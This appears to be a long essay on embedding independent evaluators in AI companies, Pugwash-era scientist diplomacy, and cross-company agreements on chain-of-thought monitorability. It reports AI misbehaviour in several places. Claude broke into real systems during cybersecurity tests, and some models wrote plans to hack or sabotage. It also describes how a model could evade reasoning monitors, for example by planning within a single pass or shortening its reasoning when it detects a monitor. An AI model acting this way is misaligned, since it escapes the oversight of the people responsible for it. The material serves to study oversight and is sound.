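Six days later a coalition of evaluators published its conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signers wanted evaluators to have full control over what they wrote. They also said an AI company should not own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on their findings. They wanted each company to use several evaluators with different expertise and to tell the public when those evaluators disagree.

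The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists further conditions, including access to the company's board, protection from retaliation, and the same access to systems, data and offices as an internal assessor would have. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, and Stuart Russell. More than 100 people signed at first, and the number is now above 200, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, founded and chairs the forum.

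Anthropic broke one of these conditions on the day they came out. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Constantin reports that no customer uses Anthropic's coding tool on a larger scale than Accenture, and the signers wanted to rule out evaluators with this kind of other business. Anthropic said there was no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, and that the money ought to come from a shared or government fund.

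OpenAI set out its own plan on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a wide list of questions for assessors: whether the evidence supported OpenAI's safety cases, whether staff had followed them, and whether its training methods rewarded deception. OpenAI would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, much as software makers do, and could ask for redactions. But OpenAI named no assessors, and instead of the desks promised earlier, it said only that evaluators might come into the offices for the most sensitive work.

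### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump announced that AI executives had signed a voluntary agreement on safety standards. He called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mark Zuckerberg said the agreement would involve internal risk reviews and outside auditors.

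In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) agreed to the accord's first deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By the end of January, each must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee review whether it is complying.

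These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31 and get no audit report for years. Still, the accord covers Meta and xAI, which had shown much less interest in outside scrutiny than OpenAI and Anthropic. A norm could begin if all six companies hire credible auditors, because a company without one would then look careless.

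### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

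Anthropic began carrying out its pledge within five weeks. The best evidence of the pledge's value comes from METR's reports, which cover work done before and after the company opened up to outside evaluators.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under the old terms. It came out on 20 October. They read only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. They agreed that in July the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic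 had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

METR had much deeper access for its next assessment. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. An evaluator can't tell how quickly a whole company is advancing just by using an API to test how well a model performs a task.

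Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The worry is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help a careless rival. METR could still state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

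METR also thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up research. The assessment may have pushed Anthropic to disclose this, though the company had already warned that it might meet the threshold soon.

The company made a real concession by letting METR publish two weeks before Anthropic's share sale. It might have hurt Anthropic less than it seems, since some investors probably saw faster progress as good news.

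### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company:

- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it will look at training, testing and use within the company.
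- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including anything that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and cheating.

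In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls all four good choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

The pilot gives evaluators much less than Altman had promised:

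| | Altman's promise in September | OpenAI's pilot in November |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access like an employee's | Selected models, records and questions, for a limited time |
| Staff interviews | Implied by employee-like access | Apollo may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved |
| Internal messages | Implied by employee-like access | No access to Slack, where staff discuss their work |
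| Redaction | A right to publish findings | OpenAI can ask evaluators to remove confidential information, and they can say how this affected their conclusions |
| Publication | A right to publish findings | Evaluators publish after OpenAI's review, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

The rules on interviews are stricter than the table shows. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety check. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and the records are inconclusive, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused and how that limits its conclusions. If the engineer isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. An employee who fears for her job is unlikely to speak up under those conditions.

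Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. The team can study at least one internal-only model but can publish only what it learns about released ones. After the Hugging Face attack, that restriction is a serious gap. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, so people with authority over the company will see findings about unreleased models even if the public does not.

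### The critics and OpenAI's reply

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes two researchers who found these terms inadequate. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews are essential because employees "tell you what you're missing". She also objected that none of the evaluators could read internal Slack messages.

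Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, was one of the three employees the company dismissed on 1 October. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but Transluce, which agreed to the terms, also wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

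OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It said evaluators could ask to talk to staff not on the approved list and had a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said evaluators would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

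A cautious start is defensible, because a company that lets outsiders read everything on the first day could leak secrets or expose its staff's private conversations. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. The point about standards is weaker, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published a general standard for outside evaluations in December 2025 and its conditions for embedded evaluations two months before the pilot. Anthropic gave METR wider access a month earlier, with no more official guidance than OpenAI had.

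Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI is running the pilot voluntarily, and he hopes it will lead to something better. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI may well be meeting the accord, which requires less than the pledge did. But the promise of employee-like access lost much of its content within nine weeks, before any evaluator had used that access to publish something the company disliked.

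### What evaluators changed

Outside review has already led a company to find an incident it had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while collecting records to send to METR, staff found some that the first search had overlooked. These showed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

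Anthropic's staff, not METR, found that incident. They found it because they had to prepare their records for someone else, much as written queries made Quaker meetings look into their members' conduct.

At OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing how well the company monitored its internal AI agents. METR reported in October that the monitoring had gaps. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its strongest models, which uses a lot of computing power. The company had begun expanding its monitoring in August because of the Hugging Face attack, so it might eventually have done this without the outside test. The test probably helped OpenAI see which parts of its monitoring to examine and made the work harder to put off.

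The attack also explains the timing of both companies' promises. But without the AI safety community, the companies would have had few qualified people to invite. METR began developing its methods before GPT-4 came out, when there was little commercial demand for them. Amodei named METR in his pledge as the kind of evaluator he meant.

### How independent the evaluators are

Critics see those close ties as a problem. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the forum's twelve members share funders and staff with each other and with the AI industry. For example, a METR board member used to advise Transluce, and the head of another evaluator, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy.

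In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looks for loopholes in the forum's standard on independence. The standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also cannot account for an evaluator's hope of being invited back. An evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason to go easy on it, even if the company doesn't pay them.

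METR's record is some evidence against this. It criticised Anthropic's risk report five days after the company announced METR's new access, and it published another critical review in November. METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and weeks later OpenAI chose METR for its pilot. But outsiders can't see which criticisms evaluators soften or leave out.

Groupthink could also distort findings in the other direction, by making evaluators who expect AI to be dangerous too quick to see danger in unclear evidence. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Using evaluators with different views would help with both problems, which is one reason the forum asked in its letter for several evaluators at each company.

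### When a company refuses

If an AI company refuses to show an outside evaluator a training record, the evaluator can publish only the fact that it refused. This differs from software security, where a researcher who has found a flaw can publish it after 90 days if the software maker ignores the report.

If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce's agreement lets it raise the matter first with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives, and finally with the board committee that oversees safety. If OpenAI still refuses, Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and how the refusal affected its conclusions. METR has a similar right to disclose Anthropic's redactions. These rights make it harder for a company to hide a refusal, but the evaluators still cannot force it to hand over the record.

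An evaluator can also leave and say why. That would embarrass a company that had advertised its openness, and it might alarm customers or the company's own researchers. But the evaluator would lose its access, whereas a security researcher who falls out with a software maker can keep testing its products. The company could also replace the evaluator with a firm that asked for less.

Only a government can require a company to accept outside evaluators. In his November essay, Amodei called for a law requiring embedded evaluators, which would make them more like the bank supervisors he had compared them to. European officials already have part of this power. Under the AI Act, they can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to examine it, and fine a company that refuses.

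## Pugwash: unofficial talks between scientists of rival states

In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to talk privately about nuclear weapons. They had no authority to inspect weapons factories or sign treaties, but some of them could present their views to their governments. At later meetings, American scientists persuaded at least one influential Soviet colleague that missile defences were dangerous, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting them. Historians cannot prove that the talks led to the treaty, and they have even less evidence that Pugwash changed what weapons scientists expected of each other.

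### A petition and a resignation

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had already tried petitioning and quitting. The physicist Leo Szilard had pushed for the project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but by July 1945 Germany had surrendered. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They accepted that he might then have to use it. They warned that if rival powers held such weapons without any control, every nation's cities would be in danger of "sudden annihilation".

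General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was already working against them. Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest* reports that he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser on 4 July to ask how to combat Szilard and his colleagues. Neither the president nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Szilard Petition*. Someone later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online with notes on these lists, concludes that officials probably used them to retaliate.

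Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He resigned late that year when he learned that the Germans had given up on theirs. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. According to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009), security officials suspected him of spying and did not let him tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His resignation therefore could not prompt others to speak up the way Jacob Coxon's did at Anthropic.

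Both protests came too late to matter much. Szilard's group wrote when the bomb was almost ready, and the project could easily continue without Rotblat. Secrecy also kept them all from appealing to the public.

### The manifesto and the first meeting

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to a packed hall in London. Its eleven signatories included Rotblat and Albert Einstein, who had died that April. The manifesto warned that the hydrogen bomb threatened the future of humanity and asked scientists to "assemble in conference". Such a meeting had only recently become possible, because Soviet and Western scientists had hardly any contact until Stalin died in 1953, as Rotblat recalled in Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*.

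Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the first conference. Kraft and Sachse (2020) explain in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that the conference's organisers, who were scientists, wanted a small, select group whose members could take ideas back to their governments, rather than a mass movement. Szilard's petition had failed to reach the president through official channels, and the new group hoped to do better through personal contacts.

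### Lunches, sketches and friends in government

A committee of five, including Russell, Rotblat and the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, decided whom to invite. Participants could repeat what they had heard but not say who had said it. They came "representing nobody but ourselves", in Rotblat's words, so a physicist could suggest an idea that would have looked like an official offer from a diplomat. AI researchers at rival companies often know each other already, but the Pugwash organisers had to help participants get acquainted, so they set aside small rooms for unplanned conversations and arranged concerts, picnics and walks.

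The organisers also hoped that shared scientific training would help people from hostile countries reason together. This worked only some of the time. Kraft and Sachse report that delegates took national positions at every meeting, especially during crises.

In *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, the American arms control analyst Donald Brennan (1963) describes a conversation outside the main sessions, over lunch in England in 1962 with Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet general. Talensky said that a friend of his commanded a division with nuclear weapons and might use them without permission if the division were about to be destroyed. Brennan asked what would happen if each weapon had a combination lock and only a distant headquarters knew the combination. Talensky replied that some clever fellow would find a way around it.

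Brennan later drew the same scheme for Lev Artsimovich, a leading Soviet physicist. After studying the sketch for about half a minute, Artsimovich pointed out that the headquarters would become an attractive target. Brennan suggested building protected alternatives. Artsimovich put the sketch in his pocket, and Brennan was sure he would take the idea home. Brennan's notes don't show whether anyone in Moscow acted on it.

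Brennan used the same method on a harder problem, the Soviet objection that foreign inspectors might report where its missiles were. He proposed putting the missiles on vehicles and delaying the inspectors' reports. If a report took five hours to get home and a missile could travel at 40 kilometres an hour, the missile could by then be anywhere within 200 kilometres of the reported position. If each bomb destroyed missiles within 10 kilometres, an attacker would need at least 400 bombs to cover that area. Artsimovich called the idea ingenious but not very important. Brennan agreed, but Soviet delegates kept raising the objection, and he wanted to show them that it had a technical answer.

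These conversations could influence policy only if someone passed them on to governments. Soviet participants such as Skobeltsyn belonged to an elite with direct links to the Kremlin. Rotblat and some other Western founders were outsiders at home, so they needed colleagues with better connections. By the early 1960s the conferences were attracting people close to Western governments, including Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and government consultant, and Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser.

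### Sealed boxes for a test ban

In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to agree on a ban on nuclear tests. Each needed to know that the other was not testing secretly underground, and only vibrations in the earth could give the first sign of such a test. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* reports that experts from both sides had agreed that a large enough network of recording stations would identify at least 90% of five-kiloton disturbances and locate them within about five miles. Smaller explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans also wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites.

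American scientists who had attended the 1962 conferences said that inspection was still the main obstacle in November of that year. One of them, the biologist Matthew Meselson, explained that the Soviet side saw secrecy as compensation for having fewer missiles (Bevard, 1962), and every foreign visitor threatened that secrecy.

At one of those conferences, American and Soviet scientists worked out a partial solution called the "black box". Each side would accept sealed instruments on its territory that recorded vibrations automatically. Foreigners could check the records without keeping staff there, and the seal would stop the host country from altering the records. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered Kennedy three automatic stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. The Americans lowered their demand to seven inspections but would not go below that.

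The two governments then avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, so neither had to accept a black box. Both carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

British Pugwash (2025) credits the 1962 meeting, and the international discussions after it, with influencing the treaty. The December offer is good evidence that the idea had reached the top of the Soviet government. But the final treaty did not use the idea, and Kennedy and Khrushchev had other reasons to agree. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both in October 1962, and voters feared radioactive fallout. The two leaders also had another unofficial channel, the American editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages between them until the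 month of the treaty.

Experts do not always agree once they discuss technical details. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, in Physics Today, recounts how American and Soviet seismologists argued over the same measurements at official talks in 1959. The Americans emphasised the limits of a monitoring system, and experts generally read the data in ways that suited their own governments. Yuri Riznichenko, who spoke for the Soviet side at those talks, also came to Pugwash in 1962. People who have to defend an official position may find it easier to look for a compromise when they meet unofficially, though the politics had also changed by 1962.

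### The case against missile defences

Anti-ballistic missiles are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American strategists argued that these defenses would make war more likely, even though they kill nobody unless someone attacks.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and either could destroy 800 of the other's by striking first. The victim would fire back its remaining 200, and if nothing can stop them, neither country has a good reason to attack. Now suppose each country builds defences that can stop 200 missiles. Whichever country strikes first escapes retaliation, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire before the other. Each can also restore its ability to retaliate by building more missiles, which is often cheaper than building defences, so the defences would also speed up the arms race.

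American experts developed this reasoning in the United States. Adler describes Pugwash as a "switchboard" that connected them with people on the other side. Pugwash's Soviet participants did not at first accept that each side should protect the other's ability to retaliate, according to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019).

The best-documented change of mind is that of Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group. At a conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, he argued in favour of missile defences. Later that year, after several informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic to limiting them. Two Americans who knew him before and after the meetings credited them with the change. The meetings took place outside the main conferences, but the participants had met through those conferences.

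Soviet leaders took longer to accept the argument. When President Johnson met the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, the Americans proposed limits on missile defences, and Kosygin rejected the idea that defending one's people could be wrong. Five years later, the two countries signed a treaty limiting each to two defended sites. They cut the limit to one each in 1974, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

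### Documents and inferences

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the fullest case that Pugwash helped bring this about. Evangelista interviewed participants and used the archives of the Soviet foreign ministry, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Academy of Sciences. He concludes that scientists and activists working across borders sometimes played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

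Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a 2022 case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, checked each step of this argument. The evidence gets thinner as the argument moves from the conference to the Kremlin:

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| American scientists argued against missile defences at Pugwash and related meetings | Strong, from participants' accounts |
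| They changed Soviet scientists' minds | Strong for Millionshchikov, inferred for most others |
| Soviet scientists had access to the country's leaders | Strong, from their posts and personal ties |
| They used that access to argue for limits | Very little direct evidence |
| The leaders agreed to limits because of them | Inferred from the timing and from what the leaders said |

Soviet officials followed the discussions. At a conference in 1967, a leading scientist and a military official disagreed about missile defences, and political leaders took notice. The Soviet government also began to use the American argument in public and in private. But its negotiators may have adopted the Americans' language only to show they were ready to make a deal.

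One of Evangelista's most valuable documents is a report that Millionshchikov wrote in September 1972, four months after the treaty. Millionshchikov was trying to persuade the government to keep supporting Pugwash, so he had a reason to exaggerate what it had achieved. Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than he had hoped, according to interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994). Pugwash's own records are also incomplete, because its leaders avoided writing down anything sensitive. This secrecy let people speak freely, but it makes it hard to find out what their talks achieved.

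Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with the United States, and their missile defence projects had gone badly. They could also hear the argument against defences directly from American officials. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the leaders had already given up on the technology or that they still had hopes for it. In the first case they might have agreed anyway, and in the second the scientists' advice was crucial.

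Those odds seem fair. Soviet scientists probably helped their leaders understand why the Americans wanted limits, which must have made the negotiations easier. They are less likely to have talked the leaders out of a weapon that worked. Pugwash is one of the most famous examples of unofficial diplomacy, and Rani chose it as a likely success, so it is weak evidence of how such talks usually turn out.

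Both sides gave up less in the treaty than it might seem, since neither was about to build a defence of its whole territory. Limiting defences was supposed to remove one reason for building more missiles, but the Soviet stockpile grew from about 15,000 warheads in 1972 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. Still, the treaty was part of the first arms control agreement the two countries had negotiated between themselves, and it made later ones easier to reach.

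### Suspicion and control

Many Western officials thought Moscow was using Pugwash. American critics called it a communist front, and Soviet hardliners accused it of serving Western imperialism. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade some government advisers to pursue separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Cyrus Eaton, who had funded the first meeting, became an embarrassment because he was openly friendly with Khrushchev, and the American members eventually cut ties with him.

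The suspicion had some basis. The Soviet government chose its delegates for their political reliability, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. At least one was an agent of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Brennan saw how limited the delegates' freedom was when members tried to start a Pugwash journal on arms control. The Soviet editors plainly wanted it, but in 1962 they admitted that they could not distribute a Russian edition freely in the Soviet Union, and the plan collapsed. Brennan guessed that officials had realised they might have to print sensitive articles they could not control.

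Government control also made the Soviet delegates more useful to anyone who wanted to get an argument to the Kremlin. They had to be careful about what they said in public, but officials trusted them and wanted to hear what they had learned. British ministers could ignore their country's physicists, who were free to criticise the government.

### What weapons scientists expected of each other

The founders also wanted to change their own profession. In 1958 the third conference issued the Vienna Declaration, which included a section on the responsibilities of scientists. Kraft and Sachse see Pugwash as important in the history of that idea. But a declaration is weak evidence of a professional norm. Better evidence would be weapons scientists criticising colleagues for particular work, or refusing in significant numbers to do it themselves, and Pugwash did not bring about either on a large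 scale.

Pugwash could not easily condemn weapons work, because it needed weapons scientists to attend its talks. William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, attended the Cambridge conference in 1962. Scientists like him were worth inviting because they understood the weapons and their governments listened to them, but they would probably have stayed away if the other guests had treated their work as shameful. Quaker meetings did not have this difficulty and could expel slaveholders, because they wanted to change the slaveholders' conduct.

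Pugwash enforced a norm of discretion among its participants. Its leaders kept their distance from people who attracted unwelcome attention, and by the early 1960s they regarded Russell, Szilard and the chemist Linus Pauling as troublesome. All three became less involved. Two of them had helped to start the scientists' campaign against nuclear weapons, but their public activism did not suit an organisation that relied on quiet conversations with officials.

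Rotblat still hoped for a stronger rule. When he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, he proposed in his lecture a voluntary oath for scientists, like the Hippocratic Oath. Weapons laboratories have never required employees to take such an oath, and they still find physicists willing to work for them.

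## Agreements between researchers at rival AI companies

Some safety practices work only if rivals adopt them together. A company can test its own models for dangerous abilities whatever its competitors do, but if it alone gives up a design that makes models cheaper or more capable, competitors who keep that design will overtake it and the danger will remain. The best-documented case is chain-of-thought monitorability, the extent to which people can tell from a model's written reasoning what it is about to do. In July 2025, researchers from several leading companies warned that the industry could lose it. Three companies now publish measurements of it, the results have mostly got worse, and no company has publicly accepted a shared limit.

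### Early meetings

The Future of Life Institute held a private conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind and before OpenAI existed. Participants published a letter calling for research on safe and beneficial AI, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to fund some of it. In January 2017 the institute held another conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever signed, but their signatures did not bind DeepMind or OpenAI, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. The biologists' conference had led to conditions on grants within 16 months, but no funder backed the AI principles.

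Chinese and Western scientists have met since October 2023 in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose organisers include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that countries could verify. Most of the signers were academics, and their statements bound no company or government. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra arguably crossed the line on cyberattacks in September 2026. It was the first model to reach the company's critical level for cyberattacks, according to Forkast, and OpenAI sold it after adding safeguards.

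The Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI and Anthropic held similar private talks with Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, but no public agreement followed.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A separate program, the monitor, can read it and block or report anything suspicious. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" when they misbehaved. OpenAI has said that its monitoring would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack if it had been running, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

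Models need this text to solve hard problems. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers to produce each fragment of a word. A long calculation doesn't fit into one pass, so the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, much as people do long division on paper. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can do one step. A problem with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, takes at least ten passes, and the model has to use the text to carry its results from one pass to the next.

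A monitor can therefore read some of a model's reasoning, but it may miss the part that leads to harm. A model might plan something harmful in a single forward pass and write down only innocent-looking steps. Some harmful actions also need hardly any reasoning.

### How companies could lose it

Developers can accidentally spoil a model's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for a correct answer regardless of how it got there, so nothing in the training keeps the reasoning in ordinary English. Penalising a model for writing that it plans to cheat can make things worse, because the model may learn to cheat without writing it down. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has promised not to train directly on the reasoning of its frontier models. A company can keep that promise even if its rivals don't, because it gives up only modest benefits, such as shorter and tidier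 reasoning.

Companies would lose much more by giving up some new designs. A looped transformer sends information through the same layers several times before it writes anything. With ten loops, the model in the example could finish all 1,000 steps in one pass, leaving a monitor nothing to read. Other experimental models reason entirely in internal numbers. Davies and Bearman think such designs could be significantly more efficient and capable, and that each company may hesitate to avoid them without knowing that its rivals will do the same.

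Ordinary progress can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. According to the study, monitoring is likely to get harder as models become more intelligent, so a company that wanted to avoid the problem completely might have to stop improving its models.

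### What the 2025 paper asked for

The 41 authors of the July 2025 paper included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, but nobody from xAI. Like the scientists at Pugwash, they spoke for themselves and not for their institutions. They asked developers for three things:

| Request | What had happened by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Develop standard tests of monitorability | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had tests, but defined and measured things differently |
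| Publish the results in system cards | All three published some results |
| Take the results into account when deciding what to train and release | OpenAI reported a substantial decline in Astra and released it |

Under the paper's recommendations, a developer could still adopt a design with unreadable reasoning if it weighed the decision and explained it in the system card. Korbak and colleagues also warned that a firm promise to preserve written reasoning in its current form might rule out better safety methods. This moderation probably helped people from competing companies sign the same paper, but it also meant that OpenAI could release Astra without clearly going against the recommendations.

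OpenAI published a set of tests in December 2025. In March 2026, it became the first developer to report in a normal system card how much a model's written reasoning helps a monitor. For example, if a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful actions by watching what a model does, and 85 when it can also read the reasoning, the gain is 25 percentage points.

According to Davies and Bearman's audit, all three companies were fully reporting this gain by October 2026. They only partly reported on four other areas the audit checked: outsiders' access to the raw reasoning and the model's design, how readable the reasoning is, whether it is genuine, and how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses.

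It takes several tests to establish whether a model's written reasoning is genuine. A researcher can add a hint to a question and see whether the model uses it without mentioning it. She can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model was probably not relying on the text. Or she can reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact words may have been carrying hidden information. None of the three companies reports a full set of such tests.

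Three rivals thus met much of a voluntary request within about 15 months. The AI safety community deserves a good deal of the credit, because its members wrote the paper and some of them ran the research at these companies. European rules may also explain part of the change. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that the EU's code of practice turns what the paper asked for into a filing to the European AI Office. OpenAI faced bad press and questions from a US senator over the figures it published for Astra.

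### Harder to monitor

In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. A model that cannot control its reasoning cannot easily hide anything in it. Six months later, Astra scored 60.9% on controlling its reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Forkast reports. Astra could also do many more tasks without written reasoning. In one test, just telling it that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to the system card, which Gizmodo quotes.

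OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade its monitors, but mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which OpenAI has not clearly confirmed.

The decline at other companies looks smaller. Anthropic reported a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1's control over its reasoning. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though the model's reasoning was still readable and its control over that reasoning had not increased after accounting for reasoning length. On 2 December, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from its tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models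 monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The loss may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of other training. The result is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that the method would work on a looped model that doesn't need to write its reasoning down.

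### The search for a shared limit

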